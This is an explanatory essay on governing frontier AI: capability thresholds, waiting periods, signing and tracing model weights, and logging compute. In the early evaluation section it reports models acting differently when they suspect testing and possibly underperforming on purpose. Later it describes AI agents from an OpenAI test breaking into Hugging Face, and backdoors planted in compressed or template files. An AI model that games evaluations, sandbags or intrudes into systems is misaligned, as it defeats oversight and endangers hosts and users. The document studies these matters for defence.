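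A model's success in a test for a dangerous capability is informative, but its failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. The practical question is therefore often whether a developer can rule the danger out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had definite evidence that its model could give such help. Stricter duties should therefore apply when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, because a rule that required proof would have imposed nothing in either case.

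That wording would add duties to more and more models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that companies justify releases partly by putting upper bounds on risk. If a model can't do some easy step that an attack requires, it can't carry out the attack. Once models pass every such test, the tests can't rule out any attacks. The post suggests replacing them with problems that no human has solved. That would make the tests somewhat harder again, but failing to prove a theorem is weak evidence that a model can't help with a virus.

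Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said so to Anthropic's testers. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so the ordinary tests had made its behaviour look better than it was. A model could also hide an ability, which those tests did not measure, by answering badly on purpose. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of testing as loss falls further, which would make the tests less reliable as testing becomes more important.

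Any threshold based on test scores is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov cites a frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, so that range spans about five months of progress. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated faster than it used to, because the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

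Anthropic's draft for a federal law relies even less on measurement. It would allow the government to block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The thresholds are exact, but someone has to predict whether a model would cross them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports such a power but doubts that anyone can use it without making contested judgement calls. Those may be acceptable for blocking a release, which is rare and which officials can debate at length. They are unsuitable for record-keeping, because an engineer needs to know promptly whether to switch on a log.

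### Size and spending

California already combines a FLOP threshold with a test of developer size. Its fullest duties apply to developers that have trained a model above that threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Accountants know how to check revenue, and the condition spares university laboratories and small start-ups from those duties.

A revenue threshold would exempt a new company with $5 billion from investors and no product, and it might also exempt one that gives its model weights away. Spending on computing better reflects what a developer can build, provided the rule counts chips that a partner supplies free or at a discount.

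A company-wide measure also covers work that rules about single models would not. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, objected that a limit on models lets a company keep improving its methods in small experiments and apply them once the limit lifts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing and cap the share used for capabilities research, which falls from 66% to 20% in the paper's example. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Using a company's total computing only to decide whether it must keep the fuller log is simpler, because nobody has to classify the research first.

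### A wait after each more capable model

Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

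A waiting period would probably delay AI progress only modestly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and waiting 14 days by about two weeks. All these estimates are far below the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer almost too inadequate to comment on and wants the race stopped. Lifland also wants a pause but thinks the trial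 is worthwhile as practice.

For record-keeping, having a fixed point at which to do the work matters more than the length of the delay. Whenever a developer finishes a model better than its last, it has a set number of days to sign the weights, close the compute log and run tests before its own researchers start to depend on the model. Nobody has to know which ability is dangerous for this trigger to work. Fourteen days is ample for signing, but probably too short for a study with human novices.

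The rule would need to define carefully what counts as a "significant" advance and when the wait begins. A company could otherwise avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps, though Lifland's estimates generously assume that it applies to every step. A company could also keep training a model indefinitely so that the wait never begins. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic are still pretraining their older models. Starting the wait when staff first use a version for real work would prevent this delay, and an audit trail of internal use would provide the date.

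### Too early or too late

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is far too low. He argues that it is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden small developers to the advantage of rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October, Sacks had warned that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

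The factor of 100 may hold for the very largest models, but it can't hold for most of the Claude models of 2026, which were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, less than ten times the threshold. The prediction about Silicon Valley is more persuasive, because a training run that costs $14 million today will cost less as chips improve. But better methods will also let developers reach today's frontier abilities on the same budget, and a small company's model can do as much harm as a large company's if it has the same abilities. Sacks's complaint is therefore mostly relevant to how heavy the duties are.

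A single threshold for both record-keeping and outside testing would require the records too late or the tests too early, as a rough calculation shows. Let p be the chance that a model just above the threshold is dangerous, C the cost of a duty, and H the harm the duty would prevent if the model is dangerous. The duty is worth imposing when p × H is greater than C, or p is greater than C/H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is $100 million. Signatures and logs that cost $200,000 are worth requiring if p exceeds 0.2%, but a programme of outside testing that costs $10 million is worth requiring only if p exceeds 10%.

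A threshold set too low is also easier to correct than one set too high. A government can raise a low threshold with only some effort wasted, but lowering a high one still leaves models in use whose training nobody logged. However, regulators seldom give up powers, and engineers who see one harmless model after another cross the threshold will start to treat it as a formality. Both are reasons to keep the early duties light. On the other hand, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, shares the Institute for Progress's worry that unprepared politicians will adopt a flawed measure.

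### Basic records for everyone, extra duties above a line

Developers should therefore keep basic records whatever their models can do: a signature on the weights, a statement of provenance, a compute log and a simple audit trail that also covers their own staff. There still has to be a compute floor, so that students training small models don't have to keep compute logs. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a training run costs about $1.4 million, assuming $2 an hour, and anyone who can pay that can keep a log. The floor separates developers who can easily keep records from those who can't, so it doesn't have to follow capability closely. A firm that only adapts another company's model, as the makers of Alder Clinic did, would need to provide a signature, the parent model's digest and a short log of its own training.

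Triggers then add duties and never remove the basic ones. They might work like this:

| What happens | What the developer must add |
|---|---|
| It plans a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, or spends more than a set sum on computing | Outside checks of the compute log from the first day |
| Loss falls below a set value during pretraining | Tighter control of the weights, and a date for capability tests |
| A model better than the developer's last is ready for use | A wait, during which it completes the signatures and tests |
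| Testers find a dangerous ability or cannot rule one out | Fuller audit trails, and limits on who may use the model |

Any one of these events is enough to trigger the stricter duties. This makes the rules harder to game, but it also catches more harmless models. If three triggers each missed 30% of dangerous models, and missed them independently, only 2.7% would escape all three. If each also went off for 10% of harmless models, again independently, 27% of those would set off at least one. In practice the misses won't be independent, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss much or pushing its total compute past a FLOP threshold. More than 2.7% of dangerous models would therefore escape, so tests of the finished model are still necessary, even though they are awkward. Developers of harmless models need a quick way to have the extra duties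 lifted, while still keeping the basic records.

A named body has to keep the numbers up to date. In the United States, it could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If it met every six months, the estimates above imply that the computing needed for a given ability would fall 1.7-fold to threefold between meetings. That is tolerable, but if reviews came every three years, the computing needed would fall at least 27-fold between them. The body would need the right to demand compute totals, losses and test results from developers, since the public guesses about Claude were so far off. Because committees miss deadlines, the law could lower the FLOP threshold by a set factor at each review date unless the body voted otherwise.

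The body would also have to decide what each line is for. A line set at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run always covers a handful of leading companies, which would satisfy Sacks. But the line rises as that run grows, so models with abilities that were alarming two years earlier fall below it. A line tied to a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, has to fall every year and covers smaller and smaller firms. The rising line suits waiting periods and tests for unfamiliar dangers, which will probably appear first in the largest models. The falling line is better for known dangers, because a weapon recipe is just as harmful when it comes from a smaller model.

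## Signing model weights and recording their origin

Signatures are the easiest of the basic records to start with, because the software is free and handles models of any size. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's first stable version in April 2025 for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A trustworthy statement of origin takes more work, because anyone can sign files without knowing what went into them, or lie about it.

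### From a folder of files to a checked signature

Suppose Alder is a folder of ten weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, then has five steps:

1. The developer's program computes a digest of each of the twelve files.
2. It writes the file names and digests into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file beside the model, so nobody has to repackage the weights.
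5. Before loading Alder, the recipient's program computes the digests afresh, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature on the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) tests signature verification on one of IBM's Granite models. The signed model passes, but deleting a small configuration file makes verification fail even though every weight is intact, because one signature covers all the files. If the developer had signed each file separately, a user could combine files from different versions and every signature would still be valid.

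The manifest should cover everything that affects how the model behaves. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the standard text that software wraps around a user's request. Many publishers sign the weights and treat templates as ordinary code that anyone may edit, so the attack leaves the signature valid. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but few publishers on open repositories do this.

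Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads the model, deploys it or uses it as the starting point for another. Larger files take proportionally longer to check. At one gigabyte a second, a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes, which hardly matters after 60 days of training but is awkward for a server that has to start quickly. To avoid this delay at startup, an operator can check the files when they arrive and then keep them in read-only storage.

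### Whose key, and what happens when it is lost

A signature is of little use unless the recipient knows whose key made it. OMS supports several kinds of key, which fail in different ways.

| Key | How the recipient knows whose it is | If a thief gets it | If the signer disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | The signer supplies the public key by some trusted route | The signer has to warn every recipient | Old signatures work for anyone who kept the public key |
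| Company certificate | A certificate authority vouches for the key | The authority can revoke the certificate | Old signatures become doubtful once the certificate expires, unless someone else recorded the date |
| Sigstore identity | Sigstore ties the signature to a login | The key is useless within a short time, but a stolen login can make new signatures | The public log still shows who signed and when |

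Sigstore is a free public service that lets people sign models without keeping a key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the signer logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub or a company's own login system. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. To check the signature, a recipient specifies which identity should have signed the model. This works even after the certificate has expired, because the log contains proof of the signing.

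The log can also help the company catch a rogue insider who releases models in its name, though it can't prevent the release and only works if somebody at the company reads it. A developer may not want rivals to see in a public log that it has just signed an unreleased model. OMS also accepts private copies of Sigstore, but a developer that uses one should deposit its digests with an outsider.

The date of a signature matters most after someone steals the signing key. Suppose a thief copies the key of Alder's developer in March and the company notices in June. If recipients reject everything the key ever signed, they lose Alder, which the developer signed in January, but if they accept everything, they also accept the thief's forgeries. They can't rely on the date inside a signature, because the thief can write any date. But if an independent log recorded Alder's signature in January, recipients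 can keep trusting it, and the developer has to re-sign only the models it has signed since March.

Missing keys are a more common problem than stolen ones. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined Maven Central, a repository of Java software that has required signatures since 2005. In 2023, 97.1% of its files had a signature, but only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. Over 99% of the failures were problems with the public key, which had usually expired or could not be found. Of the eight public key servers tested, four worked reliably. Docker Hub, a repository of packaged software whose tool does most of the signing automatically, had no invalid signatures.

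A large developer should therefore automate signing. If it uses a long-lived key, it should keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key. It should also leave its public certificates with an archive that will outlast the company.

### Why a signature is not a record of origin

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the page for Meta's Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue, with a badge that marks the model as signed. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it proves that NVIDIA published those files. Unless Meta signed them as well, users have to trust NVIDIA that they are the files Meta trained. Even Meta's signature would not show which data Meta used to train the model.

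That requires someone to make claims about the training and sign those too. The training details in Tan and colleagues' scheme would work as such claims, and because they are tied to the model's digest, nobody could move a favourable claim to a different model. The scheme also covers whether the released files can run code when loaded, what security scans found, which tests the model passed, and what network and file access it needs.

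A program called a gate then checks the claims for every model before the model enters an organisation's systems, and allows, blocks or quarantines it. In one example, a team downloads a model with no signer's identity, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so the team can ask the publisher for a signature or convert the files to a safer format. If a trial run in isolation shows the model contacting an unexpected address, the gate blocks it. Tan and colleagues have only proposed this design, and they plan to measure how much delay it causes and how many harmless models it stops. The number of harmless models stopped could decide whether the gate stays in use. Few public models carry signed claims today, so a strict gate would quarantine nearly everything, and staff would soon start approving models without checking them properly.

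A developer can also sign a false claim. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the training platform, rather than the developer, write the record. This record is a bill of materials, a structured list of what went into a product, like those software companies already use for their programs. An engineer submits the data, the starting model and the settings. The platform runs the training, computes digests of all inputs and outputs, and signs the list. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature.

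On one personal computer, making the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds for training runs of 13 to 231 seconds, which is 3% of the shortest run and under 0.2% of the longest. Larger files would take longer to hash, but the training would also take longer.

The platform's main drawback is that engineers cannot run their own code on it. It accepts only approved procedures, so far for simple classification and prediction tasks, because an engineer who could run anything could also falsify the record. A frontier developer changes its training code too often to work that way. Running the developer's code in a trusted execution environment would restore some freedom, though Vandendriessche and colleagues point to the expense and to past security flaws in such hardware. In the meantime, a large developer could adopt part of this approach by having the team that runs the computing cluster, rather than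 the team that trains the model, record digests of the code and data as each job starts. The two teams would then have to collude to falsify the record.

AIBoMGen also signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole that key could forge a bill of materials for any model. The platform does not evaluate the contents of datasets, so if someone supplies a well-formed but poisoned dataset, the record will still list its digest.

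### Compressed copies

People who run open-weight models on their own computers mostly use compressed copies, which store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Someone other than the developer usually makes these copies. The developer's signature covers the original files and the copy maker's signature covers the copy, but neither links the copy to the original. A dishonest copy maker could therefore add a backdoor and still sign the result with a valid signature.

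An outsider can establish the link by repeating the compression on the signed original and comparing digests. The same approach already works for ordinary software. Independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how many compressed models would allow such a check. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, 198 contained weights. For 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration data were available. But none recorded the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the compression program, so none met the conditions for a dependable check.

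The result had to be zero because GGUF has no field for that information, so Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories themselves. The published descriptions were enough to reproduce one. After Liu and Tsai added two missing details, seven matched exactly. Those details were the precision chosen for each part of the model, which the file's label doesn't show, and a compiler setting that affects rounding.

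A computer may calculate a × b + c in one operation or two, and the results can differ because the two methods round at different points. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = −5.60. In two operations, it rounds 5.6088 to 5.61 and then subtracts 5.60, which leaves 0.01. In one operation, it rounds only at the end and gets 0.0088. Compression involves millions of such calculations, and a few will change a weight's stored value.

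In a test of four compression formats, two different types of processor produced identical files when the one-step calculation was switched off. Switching it off raised perplexity by only 0.06% in the one model that Liu and Tsai checked for quality. llama.cpp, the program most people use for this compression, doesn't switch it off by default.

Accepting near matches would be easier but unsafe. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker who spread small changes evenly could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the variation among honest copies, and a carefully aimed change escaped their statistical check. A better remedy is for whoever makes the copy to sign a manifest listing the digests of the original and the calibration file, the program version, and every setting. The calibration file has to be published along with the manifest, because when Liu and Tsai recomputed one from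 the same text, 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights came out different.

Repeating the compression exactly still can't reveal that a model's maker designed it to turn harmful only when compressed, because compressing the model correctly would produce the same harmful copy. Safety tests should therefore cover the compressed copy as well as the original.

### Further training, merges and imitation

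Outsiders can rarely repeat further training, because they would need the same data, chips and software. The claim that Alder Clinic was built from Alder therefore depends on the word of the medical firm or whoever ran the training platform. Chains of such claims are already common. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads from Hugging Face are of models at least two rounds of alteration away from the original. Each round needs its own bill of materials with the parent model's digest. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave the automatic linking of these records to future work.

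A merged model has several parents, so its record needs a digest of each. It also needs the recipe, such as "60% of model A's weights plus 40% of model B's". Merging is only arithmetic, so an outsider who has the parents can repeat it, though rounding causes the same trouble as it does with compression.

A model trained on another model's outputs shares no weights with it, so no digest can connect the two. The connection can only be recorded in the list of training data, where the developer should name the model that generated the text and give the dates of collection. But a developer that collected those outputs in violation of the owner's terms is unlikely to list them.

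Deleting a file is enough to remove an OMS signature. Anyone who has the developer's original manifest can still recognise unchanged weights by their digests, but changing one weight in each file prevents this. A recipient can't tell whether an unsigned model was ever signed, so a gate has to treat all unsigned models alike.

### Inferring ancestry from behaviour

When records are missing or doubtful, a tester can still infer a model's ancestry from its behaviour. The tester gives two models the same prompts and measures how often their answers agree. If the answers agree much more often than those of unrelated models, one model probably descends from the other or both descend from a common parent.

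*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, with 3,000 prompts per model, its test found 80–90% of the real relationships between models, and 90–95% of the relationships it identified were real. More prompts did not always help, because the test began to pick up resemblances between unrelated models. *Witness Overlap* (2026) applied the method to 176 models, finding 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly matching one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

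An error rate of one in 2,400 would produce many false matches in a search of a whole repository. Suppose a repository holds a million models, of which 1,000 descend from Alder. At those rates the test would find about 913 of the descendants and wrongly flag about 416 other models, so nearly a third of the flagged models would be false matches. The true figure could be much worse, because a single observed error gives only a rough estimate of the error rate.

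Most methods have further blind spots:

- Some compare the weights directly. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two fingerprints of this kind weakened clearly after extensive further training, while another method, TrFP, gave nearly perfect matches throughout.
- Many assume a single parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead returns a set of likely relatives, designed to include all the true ones at a confidence level that the user chooses, which suits merges better.
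- For imitation, *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures how confidently a suspected teacher model would have predicted the student's answers, compared with other models. The tester needs questions similar to those used in the imitation, and an outsider may not know what they were.
- *Stemma* (2026) needs only text answers from the suspect model, but assumes that nobody has altered the model or its interface to evade the test.

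That last assumption is the most worrying for enforcement, because the people with the most to hide will try to evade the test. Investigators can use these methods to decide whose training records to demand, but the results are not strong enough to convict anyone without those records.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its catalogue since March 2025 and says it is the first major model repository to offer signatures. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google tried on Kaggle, its repository for data scientists. The uploader submits a model as usual, and Kaggle signs it in the background with the uploader's account identity. Users can then see whether a model labelled as Meta's came from Meta's account.

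*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* counted 2.02 million commits, or saved changes, to Hugging Face repositories in 2023, before OMS. About 1,240 of them, or 0.1%, were signed, and Hugging Face's interface marked only 296 of those as verified. The researchers couldn't determine what was wrong with the others because Hugging Face declined to share the public keys. OMS signatures cover a model's files rather than individual changes, so today's share may be quite different.

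The same comparison suggests that requiring signatures raises the signing rate. Maven Central, which requires them, had a rate of 97.1%, while none of the three repositories that left the choice to publishers exceeded 1%. If repositories required signatures and also handled signing in the background, as Kaggle does, that would probably achieve more than persuading publishers to sign. NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face puts a company that already signs its models in charge of the repository with the largest gap in signing.

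Signatures also help only if somebody checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that producers sign their models, but operators still have to manually set up the check that runs when their servers download one. Red Hat distributes a tool that adds the check automatically before a server starts, but only for jobs that an operator has marked.

### Hosted models after the July 2026 intrusion

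Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, days after AI agents from the OpenAI test broke in. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications), and that it had checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

The company followed this on 27 July with a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a summary by Elastic, a security software company, the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets, and there was still no evidence of tampering with other hosted models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the agents obtained permission to write to some systems, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had shipped. The commentary calls these "bounded findings" because they depend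 on the logs that investigators recovered and examined.

There is no particular reason to doubt them. But a hospital that downloaded a model on 12 July, while the agents were inside, could easily confirm them for itself only if the model's developer had signed it with a key kept outside Hugging Face. Without that signature, the hospital would have to find a copy from before the intrusion and compare digests.

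The incident also shows a weakness in letting repositories sign for their users. Under Kaggle's plan, the repository vouches for the uploader's identity, so an intruder who controlled that part of the system could alter a model and sign it in the uploader's name. The false signature would appear in Sigstore's public log, where an attentive developer might notice it. For a hobbyist, a repository's signature is still far better than none, but the developer of a widely used model should sign it before uploading, with a key that the repository never holds.

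### Harmful models with valid signatures

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. Their publishers could sign all of these models, and the signatures would pass verification. If a publisher also included the parent model's digest, an investigator could at least see whose model had lost its safeguards, but publishers don't have to include it.

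A signature also remains valid after the signer withdraws the model. If the medical firm withdraws Alder Clinic after finding that it confuses two drugs, the old files still match the old manifest, and a hospital that checks only the signature will keep loading them. So the firm needs to publish a signed list of withdrawn versions, and the hospital's gate has to check the latest copy each time it loads a model.

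## Logging computing use and checking the logs

Nobody can work out from a model's weights how much computing went into them. Two files of the same size may have taken very different amounts of training, so a regulator who wants the total needs a record made while the chips were running. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud providers already collect the type and number of chips each customer uses, the hours, the power draw and the network traffic, because they need these for billing and catching fraud. But no provider sees the computing its customers do elsewhere or on their own chips.

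### What goes into the log

A useful log entry covers one job, meaning a stretch of work by a fixed group of chips. The entry for a day of Alder's training might list the serial numbers of 10,000 chips, a start and end time, 16-bit arithmetic, 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the digest of the training program and the name of the run. Different parties can vouch for different fields.

| Field | Best signer | What could still be wrong |
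|---|---|---|
| Identity of each chip | The chip, with a key built in at the factory | The owner leaves some chips out |
| Start, end and restarts | The server | Someone sets the clock wrongly or drops an entry |
| Number of operations, and number format | The chip, once makers build counters that resist tampering; the server until then | The operator's own software reads today's counters |
| Digests of the program and its settings | The server's trusted execution environment | The digest is right, but nobody outside knows what the program does |
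| Chip-hours, site, power and network use | The cloud provider | The provider sees only its own chips |
| Purpose, name of the run, parent model | The developer | The developer lies |
| Digests of saved and finished weights | The team that runs the cluster | The weights come from another run |

Each entry should name the run it belongs to so that an auditor can add up the run's total. Without the name, a run split into 60 daily jobs looks like 60 small projects. The log should also include failed jobs, experiments, ordinary use of finished models, repairs and idle time. Ten thousand chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the entries add up to 215,000, the developer has to explain the other 25,000.

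A developer that rents its chips can have its provider countersign the log, but one that owns its data centre would sign nearly every field itself, so outside checks matter more in that case.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Because outsiders can't yet trust the counters on chips, most totals are estimates:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised peak that goes into useful arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other. Suppose Alder's cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40% utilisation for 90 days, 1.5 times as long as in the earlier example. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

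An auditor can check the number of chips and days fairly easily, but utilisation is harder.

| Utilisation | Total for 90 days | Total for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

The 90-day run is above Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ unless utilisation falls below 13%, which would mean the cluster was very badly run. The 30-day run crosses the threshold at 38.6%. Its developer could report 37% in good faith while an auditor measures 40%, and they would then disagree about whether the stricter duties apply. To remedy this, the rule could assume a high figure, say 50%, unless the developer's log supports a lower one, which would give developers a reason to measure utilisation carefully.

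Whether a run crosses the threshold can also depend on which operations are counted. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them adds about a third to the operations the chips perform, although the training method itself does not require this extra work. A run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the repeated operations is about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP with them. Until a standard specifies which count to use, a log should give both.

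Splitting a run has a larger effect. If the developer divides the 90-day run equally among four sites, each site's log records 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. Splitting a run between distant sites used to be impractical because the chips exchange data constantly. Start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether the method would work for the largest runs.

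An honest developer can solve the problem by using the same run name at every site, but somebody has to compare the providers' records to catch a dishonest one. Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider would track a customer's accumulated chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The warnings would have to go to a common body, because if a run is split evenly among four providers, each may see too little to report.

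An auditor can also check the total against the training data. Training on a token takes roughly three times as many operations as writing one. Alder uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write a token, so training on one takes about 6 × 10¹¹, and its total of 2 × 10²⁵ corresponds to about 33 trillion tokens. If the data records show only 10 trillion, either the developer went through the data several times or the chips were doing something else.

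### Attesting a workload

A trusted execution environment can provide hardware evidence for some claims that would otherwise rest on the developer's word. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the first five of these steps for a server whose GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, are protected. The last two steps would turn the result into a compute log.

1. At the factory, the maker fuses a private signing key into each GPU. No software can read the key.
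2. When the server starts, the protected parts of its main processor and GPUs measure the firmware, the software and the settings.
3. The GPU signs its report, and the server bundles it with the main processor's report.
4. A verification service compares the bundle with a manifest of known good values.
5. If everything matches, whoever holds the secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model, releases them to the server.
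6. A small logging program, which the measurements also cover, records each job and signs the entries.
7. At random times the auditor sends the server a fresh number, and the server has to return a new attestation that includes it. An old recording of a good attestation would fail.

NVIDIA notes that attestation normally happens once, at startup. That suits a customer who wants to know that a machine is safe before sending it secrets, but Alder's training lasted 60 days, so the auditor needs the seventh step. Keeping the logging program separate from the training code also helps, because developers change their training code constantly and the verifier would otherwise have to approve a new digest after every change.

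Attestation shows that a machine started a program with a certain digest, but not what the program is for. According to Ansari, Heim and colleagues judge that attestation cannot yet support detailed checks on a workload unless someone looks at the customer's code or data. NVIDIA tells customers who ask about compliance that confidential computing, its name for the whole arrangement, "does not certify a workload by itself".

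Protection slows models only slightly, at least when they answer requests. In NVIDIA's test with a large Qwen model, it reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the requests and how many arrived at once. The company did not test training.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and, where sources disagree, takes the more cautious rating. Some appear in more than one class because a simple version is ready and a secure one isn't. These are the ones that matter most for compute logs:

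| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection, sorting workloads in cooperative data centres |
| Near term | Chip registries, identity checks on customers, attestation with today's commercial hardware |
| Needs research | FLOP meters on chips, attestation that would satisfy a regulator, proof of how a developer trained a model |
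| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that FLOP meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began today, the meters would be on enough chips between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Anyone who expects dangerous capabilities before then has to rely on server logs and outside measurements, at least at first.

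By April 2026, protection on GPUs covered jobs that use several of them, within limits, although Ansari wrote in the taxonomy that month that it did not yet do so. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) already listed support for eight Hopper GPUs and their four switches, but only for a single B200, a chip of the newer Blackwell generation. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the Hopper arrangement, attestation covers the GPUs and the switches, but the links between the GPUs are unencrypted. On Blackwell servers, NVIDIA now supports up to eight GPUs with encrypted links.

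NVIDIA says its next generation, Vera Rubin, extends one protected area across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. The company announced this at the CES trade show in 2026, according to VentureBeat, some months before the taxonomy appeared. The racks have since gone into production, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting the protection.

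The worry about scale is still justified, because a run on 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 such racks. At a conference in June, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), presented the company's method for attesting several machines together. They listed problems the industry has yet to solve, including inconsistent implementations and the difficulty of tying separate components into one system so that nobody can substitute a different machine for the one being tested.

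Chip makers also designed this protection for a different use, in which a customer distrusts the cloud company. With a compute log, the suspected party may own the building and can open the servers. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the existing features don't protect a GPU from physical attack, but argues that they needn't be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves traces. A state laboratory could open and alter one chip, but altering thousands without an inspector noticing would be much harder.

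### Recomputing samples of the work

An auditor can catch false entries in a signed log by repeating some of the logged work. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records their digest, along with the data used next. Later, the auditor picks a stretch of training at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next saved copy.

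If Alder's developer saved the weights every hour for 60 days, there would be 1,440 one-hour stretches. Repeating 15 of them would take about 1% of the original computing. If a tenth of the entries were false, the auditor would have a 79% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If only one in a hundred were false, the chance would be 14%.

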